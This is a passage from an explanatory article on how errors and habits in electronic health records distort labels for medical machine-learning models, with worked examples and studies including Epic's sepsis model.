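| Abdominal, urinary or genital symptoms | 27 of 33 (82%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |

The physicians usually examined the relevant part of the body, so most of the unsupported entries may have done little harm to patients. But these entries are a problem for developers who use the notes as training labels. "Lungs clear" is a fairly good label for patients who arrive breathless, while "ears normal" in the same notes is mostly unsupported. A model trained on these notes to predict ear disease would learn from many patients labeled healthy whose ears nobody had examined.

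Nine trainees from one program can't represent all physicians, and observers who weren't physicians may have missed quick or subtle examinations. Berdahl and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of templates from those of copying, drop-down menus or memory lapses. A later study of 49 video-recorded visits at US veterans' clinics, *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, found that nearly half of the notes contained information or observations that reviewers couldn't verify. Some of this unverified material may be accurate, since a doctor can learn things off camera.

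### Everyone breathes 18 or 20 times a minute

Monitors measure heart rate automatically, but on most wards someone has to count a patient's breaths, ideally for a full minute. A busy worker may glance at the patient and type a normal-looking number instead. In *Is everyone really breathing 20 times a minute?*, Badawy, Nguyen and Clark (2017) examined 36,966 stays at six US hospitals. On 75% of hospital days, the highest recorded respiratory rate was exactly 18 or 20. Recorded heart rates had roughly the bell-shaped spread expected of real measurements.

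Recorded respiratory rates hardly changed when patients got worse. Among 1,318 patients who moved from a ward to intensive care, the median highest rate on the day before the move was 20 breaths per minute, and it was also 20 among the 352 with respiratory failure. Badawy and colleagues had no independent measurements of breathing, so the evidence is indirect, but it's hard to think of an illness that would produce this pattern.

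Smaller studies have compared recorded respiratory rates with a proper count. According to *Improving respiratory rate accuracy* (2019), only 36% of recorded rates on one US hospital ward were within two breaths of the true rate. After the hospital retrained staff and put timers on the equipment carts, that share rose to 58%.

Loots, Dekker and colleagues (2022), in *The accuracy and feasibility of respiratory rate measurements*, had a researcher stand behind Dutch general practitioners on urgent home visits and count the patient's breaths. The doctors counted for at least 15 seconds in only 33 of 130 patients. When they counted, they identified 12 of 14 patients breathing 22 or more times a minute, a common warning sign of sepsis. When they estimated, they identified 9 of 21 such patients and wrongly judged one of 27 slower breathers to be fast. If these estimates were recorded and used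 as labels for rapid breathing, the positive labels would be fairly trustworthy, but almost a third of the negative ones (12 of 38) would be wrong.

Even when staff actually count breaths, the recorded rate can contain an artifact. Fogarty, West and colleagues, in *Error in respiratory rate measurement by direct observation*, analyzed 843,006 readings from patients with suspected or confirmed Covid-19 in Nottingham, England. Even numbers were more common than odd ones, probably because staff counted for 30 seconds and doubled the result. The warning score used in most British hospitals adds points for a rate of 21 but not for 20. A fitted bell curve predicted 32,395 readings of 21, but staff recorded only 10,312. Readings of 20 were more common than predicted, at 125,149 against 98,406. The shortage of 21s doesn't prove that staff were avoiding the threshold, since doubling can never give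 21. Whatever the reason, a patient whose rate is rounded down to 20 doesn't get the points, and they will also be missing from any label computed from the score.

### A pain score that starts at zero

Suppose a hospital wants a model to predict which patients will be in significant pain the day after surgery. The model's developer labels a patient positive if the recorded pain score is 4 or more out of 10, and the form pre-fills the score as 0. The counts below are invented. For simplicity, assume that every patient has either no pain or pain of at least 4, and that the patients on the two wards are alike.

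| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients in significant pain | 300 | 300 |
| Patients whom a nurse asked about pain | 1,000 | 400 |
| Patients labeled positive | 300 | 120 |
| Patients in pain with a stored score of 0 | 0 | 180 |

Nurses on ward A ask every patient, while nurses on ward B ask 40% of patients, regardless of how the patients feel, and leave the default in place for the rest. The label has a PPV of 100%, because every positive is real, and a sensitivity of 70%, because it captures 420 of the 600 real cases.

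A model given the ward as an input will learn to predict a 30% chance of pain on ward A and 12% on ward B, because those predictions fit the labels best. Even with no other input, it gets an AUROC of 0.64 against the recorded scores, but only 0.5, the same as guessing, against the patients' real pain. If the hospital sent its pain specialists to the patients with the highest predictions, the specialists would go to ward A, and the patients whom nobody had asked about pain would wait longer.

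Removing the ward from the model's inputs helps only if no other input reveals it. If ward B takes most of the hip replacements, the type of operation will identify the ward almost as well. Differences between software products can have the same effect in data pooled from many practices. *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* reports that what British and Dutch practices record differs considerably by software brand, even though the authorities in both countries certify the software.

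### A false "no" or an honest blank

The main defense of structured fields is that information is often missing without them. *Smoking data quality of primary care practices* (Bartholomew, Aye and colleagues, 2024) describes a rise over two decades in how often New Zealand general practices recorded smoking status, from fewer than half of their patients in older audits to as many as 95% in later ones. The national target was 90%. In Michigan's ambulance data, required items such as age were missing or invalid about 18% of the time, compared with 95% for body temperature. *Data missingness in the Michigan NEMSIS (MI-EMSIS) dataset* attributes the difference to crews entering the "bare minimum" needed to submit a report.

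Missing data can make a label almost useless. *Assessing data availability and quality within an electronic health record system* compared US records with a questionnaire that identified 329 people whose heavy smoking qualified them for lung cancer screening. The records correctly showed 41 of them as eligible, wrongly showed 24 as ineligible, and lacked the data to determine eligibility for the other 264. If a developer treated missing data as "not eligible", the label's sensitivity would be 12%, compared with 63% among the 65 people with enough data. The problem persisted in May 2026, when *Lung cancer screening completion rates and neighborhood disadvantage among primary care patients* couldn't determine how many patients in a US health system were eligible.

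A lung cancer screening program in Manchester, England, wrote to everyone aged 55 to 80 at 35 practices, whatever their records contained, and asked those who replied whether they had ever smoked. Goodley, Balata and colleagues reported in *Invitation strategies and participation in a community-based lung cancer screening programme* (2023) that 16% of respondents recorded only as never-smokers had smoked, compared with 48% of those with no smoking entry at all. Both figures are probably too high for the whole population, because the letter invited smokers and former smokers to a free check, which gave them more reason to reply.

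A recorded "never" was therefore informative, and replacing all the blanks with "never" would have made the data much worse. The false entries also mattered less than one might expect from the 16% figure. Among people who came for the check, those wrongly listed as never-smokers had typically smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for three years and had quit 34 years earlier. Only 6.5% of them had a high enough risk to qualify for a scan, compared with 45% of those with no entry. A false "never" can therefore be a tolerable label for whether someone needs a scan, even though it is a bad label for whether they ever smoked.

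The New Zealand records had a similar error rate. Practices listed 13% of 837 self-described ex-smokers as never-smokers, and 13% of self-described never-smokers as current or former smokers. In interviews for *Understanding Patient Perspectives on Digital Smoking History Data Collection*, one patient who had quit said doctors still believed, from the record, that he or she smoked a pack a day. Patients' own accounts can also be wrong, because people forget and some are embarrassed.

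A blank is better than a default for training because the developer can see that the score is missing. If the pain form had opened empty, ward B would have 600 blanks, 280 real zeros and 120 positives. Dropping the blanks would leave 400 patients, 30% of them in pain, which is the correct rate. With the default, the developer can't separate the 600 untouched zeros from the 280 real ones.

Dropping the blanks works only if nurses choose whom to ask without regard to pain. Suppose they skip patients who look comfortable, so that only 60 of the 600 unasked patients are in pain. The 400 they did ask would then include 240 in pain, and dropping the blanks would give a rate of 60%, twice the true rate of 30%. Counting the blanks as zeros would give 24%, closer to the truth. A default of "no" is a reasonable guess when staff leave a field blank because they have nothing to report.

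Fields left blank are rarely blank at random. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a Dutch study, describes six physicians who left fields empty on purpose, either in front of a researcher or by their own account, partly to save time and partly because they disliked being told what to enter. In the New Zealand data, about one in ten Māori participants had no smoking record, compared with fewer than one in fifty Pacific participants. A developer who dropped the records with blanks would lose a disproportionate number of Māori patients and test the model less well on them.

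Adding "not asked" to the options lets staff complete a required field without inventing an answer, and records which patients were not asked. The New York clinicians used "N/A" in roughly this way. Their 92 entries were useless as employment data, but they would mislead only a developer who took "N/A" to mean the patient had no job.

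## The dispute over whether more data cancels the errors, from the 2010s

Developers who train on health records usually know that the labels contain errors, but many use them anyway because they expect a large enough dataset to average the errors out. For example, Humbert-Droz, Mukherjee and Gevaert (2022), in *Strategies to Address the Lack of Labeled Data for Supervised Machine Learning*, labeled more than 500,000 clinic notes from Stanford with diagnosis codes for symptoms. They knew the codes were inaccurate, but assumed that with enough training data "the poor quality of the labels will be balanced out".

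A short calculation supports the claim that more data cancels random label errors, at least if the aim is to rank patients by risk. Critics reply that much of the error in health records is systematic, and that more data doesn't remove it.

### Why random errors keep patients in order

Suppose a label wrongly marks a share *a* of patients without the disease as cases (the false-positive rate) and misses a share *b* of patients with the disease (the false-negative rate). Assume both rates are the same for every patient.

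A patient can get a positive label in two ways. The patient may have the disease and the label catches it, which has a probability of (true risk) × (1 − b). Or the patient may not have it and the label is wrong, which has a probability of (1 − true risk) × a. Adding the two gives:

**recorded risk = a + (1 − a − b) × true risk**

Suppose a fraction a of patients without the disease are recorded as having it, a fraction b of patients with the disease are recorded as not having it, and both rates are the same for every patient. A patient's recorded risk is then a + (1 − a − b) × the true risk. If a + b is below 1, patients with a higher true risk always have a higher recorded risk, so with enough data, a model that learns the recorded risks will rank patients just as it would have with perfect labels. If a + b equals 1, the label carries no information about the disease, and if it is above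 1, the ranking is reversed.

In the invented pneumonia example from the start, a was 2.2% and b was 40%. A patient with a true risk of 5% would have a recorded risk of 5.1%, and a patient with a true risk of 50% would have a recorded risk of 31%. The recorded risks rank the two patients correctly, but the second is far too low, and if doctors treated everyone above 40%, they would miss that patient. A developer who knows a and b can fix this by subtracting a from the recorded risk and dividing the result by 1 − a − b.

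### Why a model can be better than its test score

The same assumption has a consequence for AUROC, which compares a random recorded case with a random recorded non-case. *Negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of recorded non-cases that are true non-cases. When both labels in a pair are right, the model ranks the pair correctly at its true rate. When both are wrong, the test counts a correct ranking as a mistake. When only one is wrong, the two patients have the same true status, and the model does no better than a coin toss. Adding these up gives:

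**measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (PPV + NPV − 1)**

The pneumonia codes had a PPV of 75% and an NPV of 95.7%, so PPV + NPV − 1 is 0.707. A model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.707, or 0.78, against the codes, so its developer would underestimate its performance.

This works only if the model can't predict which labels are wrong. If it can, the measured AUROC may be higher than the true one. The model described earlier that had learned every pneumonia code, errors included, had an AUROC of 1 when scored against the codes but 0.79 when scored against whether patients actually had pneumonia.

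### How many noisy labels replace a clean one

According to learning theory, if each label has the same chance *e* of being wrong, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as with perfect ones. That is about twice as many at an error rate of 15% and 25 times as many at 40%, while at 50% no number of labels is enough.

In *Learning statistical models of phenotypes using noisy labeled training data* (2016), Agarwal, Podchiyska and colleagues applied this idea to the records of 1.2 million patients at Stanford. They wanted models that identify patients with a particular *phenotype* (a condition or trait that researchers want to find in the records), and they chose type 2 diabetes and heart attack.

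Their program marked a patient as a case if the notes contained a specific phrase such as "T2DM", unless the phrase was negated or concerned a relative. Patients with no such phrase anywhere were controls. For each disease, the researchers sampled 750 cases and 750 controls, removed the phrases from the inputs, and trained a model on the remaining words, drugs, test results and codes.

Clinicians then reviewed the charts of other patients. For diabetes, the phrase label had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 81%, and the model trained on it reached 90%. For heart attack, the figures were 80% and 86%. A model can have a higher PPV than its training labels when the labeling errors follow no consistent pattern. A patient with a stray "T2DM" in the chart but normal blood sugar and no diabetes drugs doesn't resemble the other cases, so the model gives that patient a low score.

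Half of the test patients had the disease, which inflates these PPVs. If only 10% had diabetes, the diabetes model's PPV would be about 50%.

By the exchange rate, 4,135 heart attack labels with 15% error are worth 2,026 perfect ones. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test the exchange rate, since they trained on only 1,500 records per disease. They reduced the error to 15% by searching only discharge notes. When they searched every type of note, the error was 34%, and at that rate it would take about ten labels to match one perfect label. The calculation also assumes random errors. Phrase labels can easily break that assumption, since a patient with 300 notes has more chances to pick up a stray phrase than a patient with three.

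### Anchors and rules of thumb

Halpern, Horng and colleagues (2016), in *Electronic medical record phenotyping using the anchor and learn framework*, state their assumptions more exactly. An *anchor* is an entry whose presence almost always means that the patient has the phenotype. Among patients who have the phenotype, nothing else in the record must help to predict whether the anchor is there. One of their examples is the phrase "from nursing home", which is rarely wrong but misses many residents because staff can describe a nursing home in other words.

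The method has four steps:

1. A physician picks the anchors, which takes about ten minutes per phenotype.
2. A program deletes the anchors from the records, along with the three words on either side of a text anchor.
3. A model learns to predict from what is left whether the anchor was there.
4. A patient with an anchor gets a score of 1. For anyone else, the program multiplies the model's score by a correction factor.

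The correction follows from the first formula. An anchor has almost no false positives, so a is close to 0 and the recorded risk is about (1 − b) times the true risk. The model's average score on held-out patients who have the anchor estimates 1 − b, and dividing the model's scores by that average recovers the true risk.

Halpern and colleagues tried this on emergency visits at a US teaching hospital. A model trained on 200,000 patients with anchor labels outperformed one trained on 5,000 patients whom physicians had labeled by hand for seven of eight phenotypes, all except living in a nursing home. They scored both models against the treating physician's answers to questions such as "Do you think this patient has pneumonia?", so the study tested agreement with the physician's judgment.

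The second condition is harder to meet. If one triage nurse always types "from nursing home" and another never does, the model will partly learn to recognize the first nurse's patients. Halpern and colleagues say only that they tried to choose anchors that kept such violations small.

*Weak supervision* labels records by combining several imperfect rules. *Use of Noisy Labels as Weak Learners to Identify Incompletely Ascertainable Outcomes* describes a Vanderbilt project that looked for patients whose breathing had been slowed by opioids. Experts wrote rules of thumb, a program called Snorkel combined them into a probability for each record, and those probabilities were used to train a second model. Snorkel estimates how reliable each rule is from how often the rules agree, without using the correct labels. In its simplest form, this method assumes that the rules make mistakes independently.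 Copied notes can break that assumption, because several rules may match the same outdated sentence.

Humbert-Droz and colleagues also tried Snorkel. Training on its labels instead of diagnosis codes raised the model's sensitivity for symptoms by 10% on average. That run used over 800,000 notes instead of 500,000, so the extra notes may explain part of the gain.

### Training that resists wrong labels

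A large neural network can memorize individual wrong labels, especially when data is limited. *Noise-robust training* tries to prevent this. Yang, Triendl and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing label noise for electronic health records*, borrowed three such techniques from image recognition:

- **Label smoothing** replaces a label of 1 with a slightly lower number and a label of 0 with a slightly higher one, so the model has less reason to be certain.
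- **Mix-up** blends the data and labels of different patients into artificial training examples.
- **Neighbor consistency** penalizes the model for giving similar patients very different predictions.

The researchers tested these techniques for detecting Covid-19 from the blood tests and vital signs of emergency patients in England. The training set had 22,737 visits to a Portsmouth hospital, 1,182 of them positive. The researchers deliberately relabeled 10% to 40% of the positive patients as negative and 0.5% of the negative ones as positive. The techniques substantially improved the models, and combining them often worked better than using one alone.

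Even in the worst of these settings, a + b is only about 0.4, so a model could still learn the true ranking. The researchers also randomly chose which patients to relabel. Their result therefore supports using these techniques against random errors, but it doesn't show how well they would work when a hospital under-tests a particular group.

### Two hospitals with the same disease

Critics can accept this mathematics and still reject its main assumption, that error rates are the same for everyone. For example, a disease might affect 10% of patients at each of two equally large hospitals, and neither might code it in patients without it, but one might record 80% of its cases and the other 40%.

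| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity of the code | 80% | 40% |
| Risk the model learns | 8% | 4% |
| Recorded risk of a patient whose true risk is 15% | 12% | 6% |
| Recorded risk of a patient whose true risk is 25% | 20% | 10% |

Unlimited data won't change the third row. With 1,000 patients from hospital B, the estimated risk would usually fall between 2.8% and 5.2%. With a million, it would usually fall between 3.96% and 4.04%, a narrower range around the same wrong value.

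The ranking is also wrong, because a patient at hospital B with a true risk of 25% ranks below a patient at hospital A with a true risk of 15%. The AUROC formula no longer holds either. As with the two wards in the pain example, a model given only the patient's hospital can predict who has the disease no better than chance, but it would score 0.59 against the codes instead of the 0.5 that the formula gives.

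The children's hospital in Palo Alto coded high potassium much more often than the one in Toronto, so a two-to-one gap in sensitivity may be modest.

A developer can correct the learned risks for each hospital separately if the sensitivities are known and constant within each hospital. Dividing by 0.8 and 0.4 gives the correct 10% at both. Finding the sensitivities usually means reviewing charts at each hospital. If they also vary by ward, doctor or insurer, a single correction per hospital will still leave errors between those groups.

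Some systematic errors leave the order of patients by risk intact. If staff look harder for a disease in patients who seem sicker, the code might be recorded for 40% of cases among patients with a true risk of 10%, and for 90% among those with a true risk of 50%. The recorded risks would be 4% and 45%. The high-risk patients would still rank higher, although the model would put their risk at about 11 times that of the others instead of five times. The critics' argument therefore shows that a larger dataset doesn't fix the ranking when errors change the order, not that every model trained on such labels ranks patients badly.

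### Evidence that coding errors have a pattern

Kim, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Noise*, looked for such patterns in radiology. Expert coders checked the diagnosis codes on 29,826 notes and left them unchanged on 65.2% of the notes. The experts could see the original codes, which probably made them agree with those codes more often.

Many of the errors went in the same direction. The original coders often coded a symptom, such as low back pain, when the note supported a specific diagnosis, such as spinal stenosis. Official guidelines allow a symptom code only if nobody has confirmed a related diagnosis.

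The researchers then trained a model on 174,532 notes with their original codes. They measured *average precision*, which is high when the model ranks the notes that have a code above those that don't. For 16 symptom codes, it averaged 88.5% against the original codes and 48.1% against the experts' corrections. The paper elsewhere describes these as the averages for all 100 codes it studied, but its code-by-code counts rule that out. The experts agreed that three of the ten notes the model ranked highest for low back pain needed that code.

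If the errors were random, the model should have scored better against the corrected codes, as in the AUROC example. Kim and colleagues take the large drop as a sign that the errors are systematic and that the model learned them. The evidence is fairly strong for these codes, although they tested the model on notes from only one site, and about half of the 100 codes showed little change or an improvement. Most of the team worked at CodaMetrix, a medical coding company.

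A standard noise-robust technique, which assumes random errors, did slightly worse than ordinary training. The team's own method first used the experts' corrections to find which diagnoses coders tended to replace with each symptom code. It then trained the model to distinguish notes with the symptom code alone, notes with one of those diagnoses, and notes with neither. Average precision against the experts' codes rose from 48.1% to 63.3%, but with so few codes the gain was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The method assumes that coders had the same habits in the uncorrected notes as in the corrected ones.

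### The record as a product of care

George Hripcsak and David Albers stated the critics' view in general terms in *Next-Generation Phenotyping of Electronic Health Records* (2013). They argued that a health record measures a patient's condition only indirectly, because the process of care affects everything recorded in it. A high white blood cell count, for example, enters the record only if a doctor orders the test.

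Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues found in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (2011) that a simple search of the records roughly reproduced the results of a carefully checked pneumonia study. But errors in a minority of cases shifted the death rate substantially, which can happen if the misclassified patients are much sicker or healthier than the rest. Restricting the search to a narrower group improved the result, at the risk of adding new biases that would be hard to estimate.

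Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured the influence of the care process using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each type of laboratory test, they compared how well the result and the timing of the order predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test. It predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either one helped.

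Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 p.m. even when the count was abnormal, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient, so the time of a test gives information about the doctor's judgment that may not appear elsewhere in the record.

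Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models, each based on one type of test and the patient's age, sex and race. A model that also included diagnoses and drugs might gain less from the timing of the test. Some blood values also follow a daily cycle, so part of the effect could be biological.

The researchers object to calling these patterns noise, since timing can make a prediction more accurate. But their finding is also a reason for concern if a developer's labels are imperfect. The study didn't test label errors directly, because it concerned inputs and took its outcome mainly from a national death register. However, the optimists' formulas hold only if the inputs carry no information about which labels are wrong. If the hour of a blood test indicates what a doctor suspected, it may also indicate which patients the doctor examined closely enough to diagnose. A model could then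 learn to predict whether a diagnosis was recorded instead of whether the patient had the disease.

### Precise labels for the wrong target

So far the argument has been about labels that measure the right thing inaccurately. In *Target Specification Bias, Counterfactual Prediction, and Algorithmic Fairness in Healthcare*, the philosopher of science Eran Tal (2023) describes target specification bias, a form of specification error that remains even when every label is accurate. It arises when the variable the model predicts doesn't match what its users want to know.

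More data can average out random errors in training labels, just as a thousand readings from a shaky thermometer can give a good average for a patient's temperature. It can't correct labels that measure the wrong thing, just as accurate readings from the patient in the next bed wouldn't give the first patient's temperature, however many were taken.

Tal argues that the mismatch is common in medicine because clinicians usually want to know what *would* happen under a decision they haven't made yet, while the record contains what happened under the care the patient received. Suppose a hospital wants to know which surgical patients need a drug to prevent blood clots. Without the drug, 20% of high-risk patients and 6% of low-risk patients would develop a clot. Doctors already give the drug to the high-risk patients, and only 5% of those patients develop a clot. A model trained on perfectly recorded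 clots would learn risks of 5% and 6%. A hospital that used those figures to decide who gets the drug would take it away from the patients who need it most.

Correcting the labels wouldn't help, because none of them is wrong. Adding more patients wouldn't help either if doctors treated them the same way. The test score wouldn't reveal the problem, since the model does predict the clots that occur under current care. The hospital would have to estimate what happens to similar patients without the drug, for example from a randomized trial. That requires assumptions too, such as that the trial's patients resemble the hospital's.

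Tal's argument doesn't apply to every model. If a hospital only wants to know how many beds it will need next week under its usual care, the recorded outcome is the right target, and the remaining question is how accurately staff recorded it.

### Noise-robust methods on real errors

Researchers often test methods for handling wrong labels by flipping labels at random, since they then know which ones are wrong. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), Ma, Hou and colleagues compared ten methods under more realistic conditions, using seven collections of medical images that included chest X-rays, skin lesions and photographs of the retina. They flipped labels at random in some collections, and in others made errors more likely between diagnoses that a trained model could not easily distinguish. Three collections already contained errors from the way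 people had labeled them.

The methods performed substantially worse when errors were frequent or came from real labeling. One likely reason is that several of them treat an example as mislabeled if it is hard for the model to learn. Rare diseases are also hard to learn, so these methods can discard correct labels for patients who have them. Ma and colleagues found that an imbalance between common and rare classes affected the methods, and they improved some of them, partly by setting a separate threshold for each class.

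Errors from billing codes and copied notes may differ from those in image labels, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about health records. It does suggest that good results with randomly flipped labels do not reliably predict how a method will handle real mistakes.

### Buying better data instead of more

If a developer can check some of the data, choosing which patients to check may help more than adding new patients. In *RELEAP*, Yang, Pollak and colleagues (2025) tested this at Duke University's health system with a model that predicts lung cancer. Smoking is one of the best predictors, but only 9% of the 238,119 patients had a diagnosis code for it, while about 30% had a documented history of smoking. The researchers built a better smoking label from patients' own reports and from mentions of smoking that a language model extracted from the notes.

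RELEAP starts with a smoking estimate based on the codes and replaces it with the better label for 3,000 patients at a time. It can favor patients whose predicted cancer risk is uncertain, patients unlike those already checked, or patients whose predictions differ across several versions of the model. After each round, it retrains the cancer model and adjusts the mix of these three strategies according to how much the predictions improved.

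The cancer model's AUROC was 0.774 when it used the code-based estimate for every patient. It rose to 0.805 after RELEAP corrected the estimates for 63,000 patients, about a third of the training set, and to 0.807 when every patient's estimate was corrected. The number of patients in training stayed the same, so the gain came from better information about them. However, RELEAP's elaborate method of selecting patients added little, because checking those with the least certain predictions also reached 0.807.

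The result depends on the accuracy of the better smoking label, which Yang, Pollak and colleagues built automatically instead of having people review charts. Automation made 63,000 corrections feasible, whereas Agarwal and colleagues thought even 2,026 error-free labels would be difficult to produce by hand.

The other assumption is that doctors are equally likely to find lung cancer whether or not they know a patient smokes. The model used smoking as an input to predict lung cancer, which the researchers defined as at least two diagnosis codes within 60 days. If doctors look harder for lung cancer in patients they know to be smokers, they will find and code more of the cancers in that group. Better smoking data would then raise the model's AUROC partly by helping it predict which cancers doctors find.

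## Models found to have learned the record's habits, from 2017

If doctors look harder for a disease in some patients than in others, a model trained on their diagnoses partly learns which patients they checked more closely. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer gave an early example in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017). They used emergency department records to predict which patients would soon have a stroke. An earlier stroke was a strong predictor, as doctors would expect, but so were accidental injuries, abnormal breast findings, colon cancer screening and sinusitis.

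These have no obvious connection to strokes, but they are all more common in the records of people who often see doctors. A stroke gets into the record only if the patient goes to a hospital and a doctor there recognizes it. Leaving aside false diagnoses, the chance of a recorded stroke is:

**chance of a stroke × chance of seeking care for it × chance that a doctor then diagnoses it**

Suppose two people each have a 2% risk of a stroke. The first would seek care for a stroke 90% of the time and, when they did, get the right diagnosis 90% of the time, so their recorded risk is about 1.6%. For the second, the figures are 50% and 70%, so the recorded risk is 0.7%. A model trained on the records would rate the first person as more than twice as likely to have a stroke.

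Mullainathan and Obermeyer had no count of undiagnosed strokes, so their list of predictors can't show how large this effect is. It is probably small for severe strokes, because almost everyone who has one goes to a hospital, and larger for mild ones.

### Spending as a label for illness

Two years later, a team including Obermeyer and Mullainathan found a similar problem in a commercial product. US health systems used its risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

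The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of need. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because of unequal access to care. For example, if two people have the same heart failure and only one can get to a specialist, that person's care costs more and they get the higher score, even though the other may need help more.

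The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also changed what the algorithm predicted so that it no longer relied on future cost alone. This reduced the bias by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

The spending figures could be accurate, so this was a specification error. An insurer could have used the same label to forecast its budget without a problem. Illness is also an imperfect label if it comes from diagnosis codes, because people who can't get to a doctor go undiagnosed. But the result showed that developers could remove most of a serious bias by choosing a different label.

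### A sepsis model trained on bills

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics can save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are common in other illnesses. Many US hospitals therefore use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis.

Epic Systems makes one of the most widely used warning systems. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used its record software. The first version of Epic's sepsis model scored each patient from 0 to 100 by adding up weighted facts from the record, and it updated the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

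University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes how Epic made the labels. Epic counted a patient as a case if the hospital had billed for sepsis, although hospitals differ in when they bill for it. It defined the time of onset as the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

Under these rules, a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or billed for became a negative example, so the model learned to treat similar patients as safe. For patients labeled as having sepsis, the model learned to predict when a clinician would act, which could be hours after the illness began. The labels were therefore worst for patients whom staff would otherwise miss or treat late, and hospitals buy warning systems mainly to find these patients.

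### The first outside test

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and found an AUROC of 0.63. They defined sepsis by criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and they didn't count scores that rose only after a clinician had intervened.

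According to a summary by NHLBI, a US government health institute, 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these (67%) at the alert threshold the researchers used, although it would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Of the patients it flagged, 12% went on to have sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

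Healthcare Innovation's counts also allow a comparison between the model and clinicians. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but 660 of them received antibiotics no later than three hours after sepsis began. About 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed also received antibiotics in time.

| | Antibiotics in time | Antibiotics late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | about 1,685 | about 867 |
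| Flagged by the model | 660 | 183 |
| Share flagged | 39% | 21% |

The model was therefore nearly twice as likely to flag a patient if clinicians treated that patient promptly. A model that had learned to recognize the sepsis clinicians recognize would be expected to show this pattern. The pattern isn't proof, because a model trained on perfect labels would also find obvious cases more easily.

The drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 also has several possible causes, because the Michigan researchers changed the definition of sepsis, the timing and the hospital at once. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it used a definition that mattered less to patients and hospitals. A later evaluation elsewhere supports him. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which version 1 had an AUROC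 of 0.83 when the researchers defined sepsis by diagnosis codes.

Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a comparison of nine hospitals described in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### Removing what the clinicians already knew

Suppose a nurse records a fever at 8:00. At 9:00 a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood, and a lactate test, which can show that organs aren't getting enough oxygen. At 9:45 the patient's kidneys begin to fail, and the patient meets the official criteria for sepsis. If the model's score jumps at 9:10, a standard evaluation counts this as a warning 35 minutes ahead. But the doctor already suspected sepsis by then, and the orders may be what raised the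 score.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of version 1's performance came from such predictions. The study used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis by CDC or Medicare criteria. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria.

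The researchers took the model's highest score in each stay and calculated its performance three times, with an earlier cutoff each time:

| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV of alerts | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the first of those orders as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model did little better than guessing when the researchers counted only its scores from before a blood culture was ordered, with an AUROC of 0.53. Of the four types of order, blood cultures made the most difference. With fluids as the cutoff, the AUROC was 0.61. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) points out that clinicians who order such tests already suspect sepsis, so a later prediction is unlikely to change the patient's care.

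Part of this drop would occur regardless of clinicians' orders, because sepsis is harder for any model to predict earlier, when the patient may not look ill yet and the record contains less data. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without information about current orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cutoff from the sepsis criteria to the first order, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

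If the simple model's drop of 0.09 measures how much harder the earlier task was, the added difficulty accounts for more than half of Epic's drop of 0.15. The other 0.06 fits the researchers' view that Epic's model relied on signs of clinicians' suspicion. They suggest that using antibiotics as an input was one cause. The simple model's AUROC was only 0.51, so removing the orders isn't enough to make a useful early warning.

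### Epic's replies

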